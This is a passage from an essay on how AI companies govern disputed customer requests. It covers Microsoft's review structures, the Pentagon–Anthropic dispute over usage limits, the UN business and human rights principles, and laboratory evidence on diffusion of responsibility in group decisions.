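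Microsoft's more recent documents fit this account. The 2025 report assigns the reviews to the Office and describes Aether as a source of expertise. The host of Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* introduces Daniel Kluttz of the Office as the person whose team governs sensitive uses. The main text of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't mention Aether. A business that copied the training page would therefore adopt an arrangement that Microsoft no longer uses.

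The change makes practical sense because a committee of scientists with other jobs can think hard about a few difficult requests but would struggle with several hundred a year. A permanent office can handle the volume and keep its own records. But its staff review requests for a living at a company that wants to sell AI, which could make them more reluctant than a senior scientist to oppose an important deal. Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether this happens.

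In the 2026 structure, the main executive body is the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales, and it holds oversight meetings every quarter. Leaders in each division, below the council, put policy changes into practice with help from Champs in the product groups. The people who run the programme regularly meet the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

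This gives each part of the company a senior person who answers for it. Microsoft's 2025 report calls the vice presidents "accountable executives" who oversee their groups' compliance with the rules. That is a reasonable response to the problem of many hands, since directors who learn that a division ignored a review know whom to ask. But the executive who must enforce the rules in a division may also be under pressure to increase its sales.

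The Council is very unlikely to decide individual requests routinely, since it meets quarterly and more than 450 cases a year would mean over 110 at each meeting. The Office handles the cases, and a review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. For example, after the review of Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiologists' findings, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them.

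Microsoft's 2026 report doesn't explain how a disputed case now gets from the Office to senior leaders, or what happens when a vice president disagrees with the Office. Its older training material names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker, and nothing in the later documents contradicts this. An employee would still have to combine information from older and newer documents to work out who could overrule the Office.

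### What the figures show

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's sensitive-use team received more than 450 cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. Over the same period, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, compared with more than 1,300 in 2024.

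The release reviews check more broadly whether a product meets the company's standards before launch. They provide little information about conflicts with customers, because a product team can ask for a review even if no customer has demanded anything. The same is true of many sensitive-use cases. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, needed a sensitive-use review because of what it could do on its own.

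Custom work is the category closest to a customer request that conflicts with a company's values, and it made up nearly 30% of the just over 450 cases, or about 130. Of these, nearly 21% concerned health care and life sciences and 10% concerned financial services, which leaves around 90 without a published breakdown. Any custom work for police forces or armies would probably be among those 90, but Microsoft gives no number for either. Many of the 130 were probably uncontroversial, since a tool that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first can be sensitive without conflicting with anyone's values.

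Reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others, according to Eric Horvitz's website, and Microsoft says it sometimes advised teams not to proceed. But the company does not publish how many requests it refused, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals are rare or common, or whether there were any in the latest year.

A count of refusals would be hard to interpret, too. In the police case, the reviewers rejected one use, the customer then withdrew it, and two other uses went ahead with conditions. Microsoft could record that as a refusal, a withdrawal or an approval. A low count might also mean that sellers know the rules and no longer submit deals the reviewers would reject. More useful figures would show how many requests the reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or rejected, how many the customer withdrew, and how often senior leaders overruled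 the reviewers. Microsoft could publish those totals without naming customers.

The growth in reviews also doesn't show that Microsoft has become stricter. The company releases far more AI than it did in 2019, so the number of reviews could rise while the share of risky requests that get reviewed falls. To measure that share, Microsoft would need to know how many requests should have triggered a review, including the ones nobody reported.

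### Restricted and unsupported uses

Reviewing requests one by one takes time and gives determined customers a chance to argue. Microsoft therefore has other categories alongside sensitive uses, which it defines in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under a voluntary international reporting scheme.

*Restricted uses* are subject to specific limits, typically on developing or deploying the AI. The Office of Responsible AI defines them and updates the list from time to time. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), Microsoft created new restricted uses to match. It also told its sales staff not to market or sell general-purpose products for the banned practices, and banned social scoring in its terms for business customers.

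The 2026 report adds a rule for when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application. The team must first check whether the use is restricted or sensitive. Sensitive uses go to review, and restricted uses "cannot proceed".

A fixed rule protects employees better than a review does, because a seller can tell the customer that nobody present has the power to agree. It also gives the company less room to make an exception for an important client. But a restriction that only repeats the law does nothing about conflicting requests where that law applies, since those requests are lawful by definition. The relevant restrictions are those a company adopts voluntarily, such as Smith's 2020 rule on police sales. Microsoft doesn't list its restricted uses in the 2026 report, so readers can't tell how many go beyond the law.

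*Unsupported uses* are foreseeable uses that Microsoft didn't design or evaluate a system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. Product teams consider these uses when they assess a system's likely impact. Microsoft also publishes documents that explain a product's purpose and limits to customers. It published 20 of these for applications and platforms between January 2026 and the publication of that year's report.

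The supplier in the scheduling case could have listed "rating workers for pay or dismissal" as an unsupported use. This would have warned careful customers and helped the supplier blame the others afterwards, whether or not it protected any workers. A supplier can do more by building the limit into the product. Microsoft did this with Copilot Cowork, which refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. A customer could still export the agent's output and rate people some other way, but that would take more work.

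### Why leaders should have the last word

If nobody in a company has the authority to settle a dispute about a request, the sale will probably go ahead by default, because the customer is waiting and the salesperson has a target. A speaker quoted in Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) recommends an AI governance committee, with members from legal, security, engineering and business teams, to define "decision rights and escalation paths with clear accountability". Such a committee can establish who decides what, but someone still has to make the final decision on the hardest requests.

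Senior leaders are well placed for this because they can bind the whole company. A Champ can advise one team, and the Office can set requirements for a project, but only leaders can give up a market, order every division to comply and tell a powerful customer that the answer is final. Smith could publicly rule out face-recognition sales to US police departments in 2020, while a review team that reached the same conclusion would have needed someone like him to make it company policy.

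Leaders also answer for both the company's income and its reputation. A reviewer who rejects a deal doesn't have to replace the revenue, and a seller who wins it may have moved to another job by the time the harm comes to light. A chief executive can leave too, but has both responsibilities while in the post.

Executives can also be held to account. In its training material, Microsoft describes its Senior Leadership Team as "ultimately accountable" for the company's direction on responsible AI. Directors can question executives and dismiss them, and shareholders can vote directors out. Neither group has much power over people who sign a petition or serve on a volunteer committee.

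Escalation strengthens this accountability because an executive who has received a summary of the case, with several options and the trade-offs of each, can't plead ignorance. Leaders may also learn from the process. In its summary of a study by Jessica Cussins Newman that covered Aether, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that involving corporate leaders makes people more aware of the implications of decisions about AI. That seems plausible, although it is an argument rather than a measured effect.

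Critics can reply that leaders answer to the wrong people, because shareholders have a vote and the drivers and prisoners whose faces the company scans do not. Owners may press for a sale if refusing the contract would be expensive and the public would never hear of it. This is a serious weakness, but leaving the decision to engineers or reviewers wouldn't fix it. They don't answer to the drivers and prisoners either, and they are harder to remove for a bad decision.

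Escalation works less well when the leaders themselves want the contract, as Nadella did with HoloLens. The employees who objected could hardly escalate the matter, since the chief executive already supported the contract. Internal review works best when the problem started lower down, with a seller who didn't see the risk or a product team in a hurry. It is much less useful to someone who thinks the company's strategy is wrong.

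Leaders also can't decide cases that never reach them. An employee has to recognise the trigger and report it, the Champ has to understand the problem, and the reviewers have to decide that no precedent covers it. A mistake at any step can end the matter before a leader hears of it. The Senior Leadership Team is responsible for designing a process that catches important cases, but that is a weaker responsibility than the one it would have for approving a particular sale.

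Directors face the same difficulty, because they can hold executives to account for a decision only if they learn about it. Microsoft's leaders keep the board committee informed about the programme's progress, but the company hasn't disclosed whether that includes individual refusals or approvals. The public gets the totals and a few selected cases. Smith's explanations in 2019 were more useful for accountability than any of the yearly figures, because he gave reasons. Once a company has said publicly that it refused one police force because of wrongful stops, its staff can ask why it is about to accept a request from another.

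## The view that the customer should decide within the law

Microsoft's reviewers decided which of a police force's lawful plans the company would support. Some people in the industry think the police should have made that decision. In their view, a supplier should obey the law, describe its product honestly and make sure it works, while the customer chooses how to use it and is responsible for the results. The engineer who compared AI to OneNote reasoned this way.

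### Why the customer might be the better judge

Customers usually know more about their own work than suppliers do. In the scheduling case, the employer knows which jobs are urgent, who has asked for shorter hours and what it has promised its staff. If the supplier made every customer spread jobs evenly, a customer might have to break an agreement that gives senior workers first choice of overtime. A product manager whom Roberts and Zarrin interviewed said that customers are often "just closer to the decision-making process".

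A general-purpose model also has more uses than its maker can list. Emil Michael, the official in charge of AI at the Pentagon, complained about this to Pirate Wires (2026). He said the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contained 25 pages of things he couldn't do, such as planning missile or bomb strikes. He spent three months describing situations the terms hadn't anticipated, such as hundreds of drones attacking a sleeping base or hypersonic missiles leaving 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions case by case, and he objected that "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". He also claimed that Anthropic told him to phone whenever he needed another exception, which Anthropic has called "patently false".

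Whatever happened in those meetings, a supplier can't foresee every lawful use, and nobody can negotiate in 90 seconds. But this is a better argument against long lists of prohibitions than against short ones, and Anthropic ended up defending two limits, on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Michael's examples count against a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, but they have little bearing on surveillance, because a customer planning to profile millions of citizens has plenty of time to consult the supplier.

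Customers can also object to AI companies' market power. If only a few companies make the best models and all of them forbid the same lawful use, the ban works much like a law that nobody voted for. Anthropic's partnership with the Pentagon was once exclusive, according to *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), but its rivals have since made deals of their own. Competition weakens this objection because customers can go elsewhere, but for the same reason it makes a company's refusal less effective at protecting people.

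### When the customer is an elected government

In February 2026 Michael said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". "That is not democratic," he said (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He argued that Congress and the president make the law and that government agencies decide how to implement it.

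Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, told the New York Post that military AI should stay "in the hands of the people". He said that anyone who wants defence companies to be more selective about their customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy". *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That's a problem*, an op-ed from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, likewise argues that "only those accountable to the American people should wield this power".

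The US government has adopted this view in its buying rules. An *"any lawful use" term* lets the customer use a product for anything the law allows. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include this term in every contract for AI services within 180 days. His strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration refers to as the Department of War, calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

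In June President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the contract rule as applying to companies that repeatedly limit government use, but the wording could cover other conduct too.

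The same memo makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties. This is probably the most attractive part of the arrangement, because the people who decide also take the blame. An engineer who knows nothing about a classified mission would not have to answer for it.

Brad Smith made a gentler case for this view in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), while the company was bidding for the JEDI cloud contract. He pointed out that civilian authorities control the US military and that governments had already faced ethical questions about chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. He wrote that Microsoft would supply the military and argue publicly for better laws, because withdrawing from the market would "reduce our opportunity to engage" in that debate.

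A company can advise Congress without a defence contract, though Smith may be right that a supplier gets a better hearing. He also didn't apply his argument to every public body. Microsoft turned away a Californian police agency, which also works for an elected government, and Smith wrote that military work in other countries would need separate thought. He was defending one customer, and his argument doesn't amount to a general rule that customers decide.

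Luckey would sell to whomever the US government allows, so a foreign government's request would depend on US approval. He therefore doesn't have to treat a dictatorship's lawful request as if voters had authorised it. He also has a commercial interest in this rule, since his company sells to the US military. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that AI-related defence contractors have donated generously to elected officials. This doesn't refute the democratic argument, but a company that helps fund politicians' campaigns isn't simply leaving policy to the voters.

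### Shared responsibility and adjustable settings

Cloud companies divide duties with their customers through "shared responsibility" models, which they first used for security. The cloud company protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer looks after its own data and decides who may log in. The division depends on the product, so a customer that rents a bare server maintains much more software than one that buys a finished application. Microsoft publishes a version for AI.

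In the scheduling case, such a model could make the supplier responsible for testing the agent, securing it and explaining its limits. The employer would control who sees the recommendations, tell workers about them and decide whether they affect bonuses or dismissals.

Both companies could do everything on their lists and still treat workers unfairly, because each sees only part of the problem. The employer may know which workers have children, but it sees only its own staff, so its local knowledge isn't enough here. The supplier has learned that many customers use the agent in the same way, though it may know nothing about the workers' families. A better contract would require the employer to report new uses of the recommendations, and the supplier to warn every customer when it finds a pattern like this one.

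Adjustable settings leave more of the decision to the customer. Roberts and Zarrin asked about them in their case of the sales agent that exaggerated and pressed people to decide quickly but broke no law. In that case, a colleague suggests letting each customer "turn the dial" up or down. For the purchasing agent that favoured low-emission suppliers, participants imagined themselves as executives and chose whether the emissions measure should be compulsory, on unless the customer switched it off, or off unless the customer switched it on.

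The scheduling supplier could turn its engineer's proposed fix into a setting that ranges from the most efficient schedule to the most even one. An employer that chose efficiency would then share more of the blame, provided it understood the choice. A manager would understand it much better if the efficient option were labelled "May give fewer jobs to people who can't work overtime" instead of "Optimise for efficiency". The supplier would still decide the setting's range and its default, which a busy customer may never change.

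Defaults are worse when they are secret. In the purchasing case, the agent moved orders to cleaner suppliers, which raised the customer's costs and caused delays. Nobody told the customer, who thought the agent's behavior was a bug. Even someone who shares the AI company's environmental aims could object to making this change without telling the customer.

The case for letting the customer decide also depends on who a bad choice hurts, and it is stronger for the sales agent than for the scheduler. A company that makes its sales agent too pushy loses buyers, so it has a reason to make the agent less pushy. An unfair schedule mainly hurts workers, who can't change the setting. Roberts and Zarrin also told participants to assume that the people setting up each system fully understood it, but many real customers will not fully understand theirs.

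### What the law leaves open

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that the law has not "caught up" with some of the dangers of AI. Agencies are already allowed to buy citizens' data from brokers, and he worries that they could use AI on that data to work out the loyalties of many or most people. When analysts had to read such records themselves, the cost limited how many people an agency could watch, even if no law did.

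Michael replied that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet too. That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's own conduct, but Anthropic, unlike the government, can't arrest people. His stronger argument is that the US already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance". Legislators sometimes leave a practice legal on purpose, and an executive who says the law is out of date may just disagree with it.

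A government customer can also write some of the rules it has to follow. When asked about autonomous weapons, Michael pointed to regulations that the Pentagon had issued. In his June memo, Trump told Hegseth to update the department's directive on such weapons within 90 days and review it every year. In his January strategy, Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that don't come from statutes. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" may therefore be agreeing to limits that its customer can loosen after signing. Congress and the courts can still intervene, but people rarely sue over classified programmes they don't know about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy campaign group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memo "pays lip service" to constitutional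 rights.

The employer in the scheduling case can't rewrite discrimination law, and its workers can take it to court, but nobody elected it. Someone could reasonably trust the employer to decide because outsiders make its rules, or trust the Pentagon because voters chose the people in charge, but neither reason applies to both customers.

The democratic argument also wrongly equates a refusal to sell with a veto. A law that permits a use doesn't require any particular company to supply it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more government oversight of AI, objects that Hegseth could have ended Anthropic's contract but instead labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A company that refuses before signing leaves the government free to buy from another. Switching off a system during a military operation would be much harder to defend, and Trump's memo would remove companies'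 power to do so.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study, describes a less dramatic refusal. One participant, Erik, said the government offered his company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He blocked it and "tried to reason with the government" about why it was a bad idea. Officials could still have hired another company, and they now knew his reasons. But Erik was unusual, as participants consistently placed responsibility for such trade-offs on others. One, who held a senior position in AI policy, said his role was only to inform the people who would choose. If suppliers defer to lawmakers while lawmakers wait for technical advice, a law can stay out of date for a long time.

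### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under them, a company must respect human rights "over and above compliance with national laws", whether or not the state meets its own obligations. This applies to companies of every size and to their dealings with both governments and other businesses. The Principles are not a treaty, and legal liability depends mostly on national law.

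What a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm:

- **Causing:** The company's own actions or omissions bring about the harm. It should stop or prevent the harm and help to remedy any that has already happened.
- **Contributing:** The company plays a part in a harm that others also help to bring about. It should end its own part, help with the remedy and use its *leverage* to reduce whatever harm remains. Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm.
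- **Being directly linked:** The company hasn't contributed, but a customer or partner does harm that is connected to its products. It should use the leverage it has and try to gain more, for instance by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

In the scheduling case, the employer causes harm when it uses skewed assignments to decide who gets a bonus or loses a job. A supplier that knows nothing about this might only be linked to the harm. Once it knows and leaves the algorithm unchanged, it is arguably contributing, since omissions count. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, which presents a paper from a UN project on technology, supports this reading. It states that a technology company can contribute to harm that a third party does with its product, through activities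 that include designing, selling and licensing it.

If the supplier is contributing, an adjustable setting is enough only if it excludes the unfair schedules. The supplier would have to change the agent even if every customer preferred the old one. It should also consult the workers, whom neither company has asked.

The Principles give less support to a quick exit. Before leaving, a company should consider how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself harm anyone's rights. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. This fits Smith's argument for staying engaged, but only if the supplier has some influence. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term gives up the power to object under the contract, and Trump's memo is meant to remove the technical power to intervene. A supplier with no other leverage would have to consider leaving if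 serious abuses continued.

Defenders of customer choice can reply that human rights are broad and often conflict. A company that weighs privacy against security is still using its own judgement, even if it cites the UN. Under the Principles, companies should seek independent advice in complex cases and explain publicly how they deal with harm. This partly meets the objection, but the company still makes the decision.

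### Disagreements that facts would not settle

Suppose everyone agrees that the scheduling agent favours men and that the law allows it. The employer has read a plain warning and still wants the efficient setting, which a rival would also sell. Someone who thinks the customer should decide can say that the supplier has done its part, and that the workers should take their complaint to the employer or to lawmakers. An opponent can reply that the supplier is knowingly selling something it expects to treat people unfairly, and that the employer can't consent on the workers' behalf. More tests of the agent wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the employer's choice relieves the supplier of responsibility or only makes the employer responsible as well.

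In the military case, both sides could agree that the Pentagon answers to voters and Anthropic does not, but still disagree about what to do before Congress acts. Michael would let the government go ahead because voters can replace it if it goes wrong, while an opponent would wait because an election can't undo a wrongful killing. Michael says he wants guardrails too, as long as they are "tuned for military applications", so his quarrel with Anthropic is largely about who sets them.

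## Whether passing a decision to a group strengthens or weakens responsibility

Even a supplier that leaves most choices to its customers has to decide which contracts to sign, and large companies often pass the hard decisions to a committee or a more senior manager. Supporters think this strengthens responsibility because the decision reaches people who know more and have the power to stop a sale. Critics fear that everyone will believe someone else made the decision. The seller may file a report and consider the matter dealt with, the reviewers may assume the seller knows the customer, and the executive may sign because the reviewers did not object. A product manager described a similar problem to Smith and colleagues, having trusted that others had already approved a launch.

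Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for people's tendency to feel less responsible and act less responsibly when others share the decision. The decision on a single request could benefit from the reviewers' knowledge and still suffer from diffusion, so the disagreement is largely about which effect is bigger. Economists have tested parts of this disagreement in laboratories by measuring whether people behave worse when they share a decision and whom others punish afterwards, but experiments can't settle who deserves the blame.

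### Acting through someone else

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some participants, the principals, repeatedly had money to share with a recipient. Principals either chose the amount themselves or hired an agent to choose it. Recipients got significantly less when agents chose, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could keep the money without personally choosing a mean amount by hiring an agent who would choose one. Similarly, an executive could get doubtful sales approved without personally approving them by reappointing only the reviewers who approve such sales.

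*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied how other people respond when someone hands over a decision. Students from two Zurich universities were put into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Person A could choose a fair split (5 points each) or an unfair one (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the other two). In some versions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the two people who stood to lose could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

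When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96, although A had gained just as much from the choice and could have prevented it. People in A's position seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. These percentages come from about 35 people in each version, but the gap is large. Delegating also earned A the most. In a version with ten rounds, A delegated more often as the game went on, and the punishers never became harder on delegators.

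In Zurich, B was free to choose the fair split, so it was reasonable to blame B for choosing the unfair one. A different experiment, reported in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, measured blame directly and found that principals could evade it even by delegating to intermediaries who had no power. If that carries over to companies, an executive could escape some blame by consulting a committee that has no power to block the decision.

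Bartling and Fischbacher also propose dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. This method predicted the punishments better than participants' dislike of inequality or wish to repay unkindness did. Based on participants' choices, the unfair split was about 39% likely at the start and 40% likely once A had delegated. Delegating barely changed the odds, so B bears nearly all the responsibility under this method.

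The same measure gives a very different answer for a lenient committee. Suppose a doubtful sale has a 50% chance of going through, and an executive raises this to 95% by sending it to reviewers who approve almost everything. Their approval then raises it to 100%. The executive added 45 of the 50 percentage points, so the measure assigns 90% of the responsibility to the executive and 10% to the reviewers. This seems fair if the executive knew how lenient the reviewers were.

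### When no single vote decides

A committee member who votes for a sale can truthfully say that it would have gone through anyway. Under majority rule, one vote is decisive only if the other members are evenly split. Suppose each of the others independently votes yes or no with equal probability. On a committee of three, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways, two of which are ties, so the remaining vote is decisive with probability 1/2. On a committee of nine, the other eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways, 70 of which are ties, so the probability is 70/256, or about 0.27.

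The chance that one reviewer's vote decides the result falls much further when the others lean one way. If each of the other eight is 90% likely to approve a deal, a reviewer with doubts has about a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result, because that is the chance that the others tie.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people do when their own choice probably makes no difference. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to let a laboratory gas a healthy mouse. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0% of them took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if one member took the money. In this condition, 58.6% took the money and all the mice died. Laboratories would otherwise have killed all the mice in the experiment as surplus, so it saved some of them,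 but participants learned this only afterwards.

The less people thought their choice mattered, the more likely they were to take the money. Still, 17.9% of those who were sure it couldn't matter refused. Falk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 481 people, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the groups chose again, knowing how the first round had ended, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone. In a version where group members chose in turn, almost everyone took the money once somebody else had.

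A majority board differs from the mouse experiment because one selfish vote isn't enough to cause the harm. The experiment is a better model of competing suppliers, since a customer gets the system if any one of them agrees to sell. Its results therefore apply more to the excuse that someone else will do it than to review boards.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, report data consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm restrains people from using that excuse. Their 2017 working paper of the same title reported more firmly that participants did not use the excuse when the selfish act was immoral under a social norm, but were more inclined to use it when no norm existed. A company's published principles might also discourage the excuse, but only if staff treat them as a norm, which is harder after the company has rewritten them.

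### Sharing guilt, and sharing the duty to object

The mouse experiment doesn't show why people behaved worse in groups. They may have felt less guilty, or they may have felt powerless because they expected a colleague to take the money, in which case refusing €10 would save no mice. *Morally questionable decisions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2023) separated these two explanations. Groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Taking the money required one, two or three votes, depending on the version.

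The more votes were needed to take the money, the more people voted to take it. This was true even of voters whose own vote would decide the outcome, so they couldn't tell themselves that it made no difference. The effect weakened when Feess and colleagues replaced the other members' votes with random ones. People seem to have felt less guilty when other members who could have stopped the decision had agreed to it.

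Requiring every reviewer to approve a sale may therefore make each of them more willing to say yes. But doubtful sales won't necessarily go through more often, because any reviewer can still block them. On the board of nine where the other eight are each 90% likely to approve, one reviewer's vote decides the outcome about 43% of the time under this rule, compared with half a percent under majority rule.

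Several reviewers can be more or less likely than one to block a bad sale, depending on how willing each is to object. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) studies cases where one person's sacrifice is enough to produce a good outcome. Each person is less likely to act when others could, but a group has more people who might. Suppose that working in threes halves each reviewer's chance of blocking a bad sale. If a reviewer would block it 50% of the time alone, each of the three does so 25% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. If a reviewer would block it 90% of the time alone, the group's chance is 83%, lower than that of one reviewer working alone.

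The laboratory results followed this pattern, with one person doing better than a group when most participants were willing to pay to help a stranger, and worse when few were. Campos-Mercade also compared 80 studies of whether bystanders help a person in need. One person alone was more likely to help in 32 of them, and a group was more likely to produce at least one helper in the other 48. A company may therefore gain more from making one reviewer responsible for objecting if its reviewers are conscientious than if they are indifferent.

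Evidence on whom people blame for a group's vote is less settled. A 2015 experiment found that people most severely punish the member whose vote settles the outcome. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, ran a modified version with 270 participants and could not reproduce this. People mainly punished whoever first chose the unequal split. But Kraus preselected one of the options and, in some sessions, assigned roles by school grades, so the 2015 finding may still hold in its original setting. Another team has reproduced it in larger groups. If people do blame the first supporter most, reviewers who vote aloud have a reason to wait for someone else to begin.

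### From students to companies

The experiments leave out the main reason for escalating a decision, which is to reach people who know more. In Zurich, B knew nothing that A didn't, because Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to isolate the wish to avoid punishment. A review board with engineers and human rights specialists may know a great deal that a salesperson doesn't. A and B also gained equally from the unfair split, whereas a salesperson may earn a commission on a deal that brings the reviewers nothing. The results are good evidence that some people delegate to avoid blame, but they don't show that review boards make worse decisions than salespeople would.

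The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, usually among strangers. Employees have careers and reputations, and they work with the same colleagues every day, which could make them more careful or more reluctant to object. The harm in the laboratory was also certain. At an AI company, people can honestly disagree about whether a system will hurt anyone, which gives them an excuse the students in Bonn lacked. It is therefore hard to say whether the effects would be larger or smaller in a company than in the laboratory.

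Researchers can also confirm a result but reject its explanation. A 2013 mouse experiment seemed to show that trading in markets erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main effect but traced it to participants repeating the task, with or without a market. Someone could similarly blame a committee for a company's bad decision when the real cause was a reviewer who had seen too many similar requests.

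### Concerns that get lost on the way up

Suppose a concern must pass through four levels, perhaps a team leader, a department head, a review office and a vice president, and each passes on 80% of the concerns it receives. Only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) get past all four. Most concerns are lost along the way, even though everyone involved can truthfully say they passed on four out of five.

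For 80% of concerns to reach the top, each of the four levels would have to pass on about 95%. Removing two levels would raise the share that reaches the top from 41% to 64%. Adding a direct line to the top that carried 80% would do more, because only about 12% of concerns would then reach the top by neither route. That figure optimistically assumes the two routes fail independently. An employee who is afraid to tell her manager may also be afraid to use the direct line.

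Some concerns should stop before they reach leaders because someone has already dealt with them, so the calculation covers only those that leaders need to hear. If a manager closes a case in writing, somebody can check that decision later, which isn't possible when the manager just forgets to forward an email.

### A board whose answers conflict

Careful and honest reviewers can still reach a group decision that doesn't fit their reasons. Suppose a police force wants to buy face recognition, and the company approves a request only when the harm can be limited and the customer can be trusted. Three reviewers judge the case as follows.

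| | Can the harm be limited? | Can the customer be trusted? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most reviewers think the harm can be limited, and most think the customer can be trusted, so the policy seems to require approval. But most reviewers also want to reject the request, so the board's answers are inconsistent even though each reviewer's own answers are consistent.

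Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it, and it is now known as the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that changing the size of the majority doesn't remove it. On connected questions like these, no procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers if it must accept any combination of consistent views, give every member equal weight and treat every question in the same way.

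The conflict may not be rare. If three reviewers answered both questions by tossing coins, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of cases, and the rate would approach 25% as the board grew. Real reviewers influence each other and look at the same evidence, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A board can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the reasons or only on the request. If it votes on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, the police get the software even though two of the three reviewers opposed the sale. If it votes only on the request, it turns the police down but can't give them a reason that most of its members accept. A chair who knows everyone's views before choosing the method effectively makes the decision alone.

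### Why procedures name an owner, record reasons and fix the voting rule

If the company fixes the voting rule in advance, nobody can choose it to get a particular result. Voting on the reasons makes a decision easier to explain and to use as a precedent. Voting on the request is more cautious under a policy like this one, because it leads to rejection whenever the two methods give different results. A company might reasonably prefer that for uses where a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal.

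Written reasons help whichever voting rule the company uses. An executive who sees only a two-to-one vote against a police request learns very little. If she also sees that one reviewer doubts the customer and another doubts the safeguards, she can ask how the police used earlier systems and whether engineers could limit the new one. A reviewer who has to write down her own view also can't excuse herself by thinking that the others would have outvoted her.

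The owner of a request must make sure it gets a decision and answer for how that happens. Having an owner helps when concerns disappear between levels, because someone has to notice when no answer comes back. It also helps when each reviewer's vote seems too small to matter, since the owner is responsible for more than one vote. But the Zurich students readily shifted blame to whoever formally made the choice, so a company could use an owner as a scapegoat. If a junior employee owns the request while a vice president decides it, the employee becomes what Ryan and colleagues call a liability sink. An owner needs the authority to halt the request until someone with the power to decide has replied in writing.

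### Whether the company itself can be responsible

Even a good procedure can lead to a harm that is hard to blame on anyone. Suppose the board votes on the reasons rather than on the sale itself, the sale goes ahead, and officers wrongly detain drivers. Two reviewers had wanted to refuse, the third made an honest judgement, and whoever wrote the voting rule could not have foreseen this case. This is the problem of many hands again, and some philosophers respond that the company itself can be to blame.

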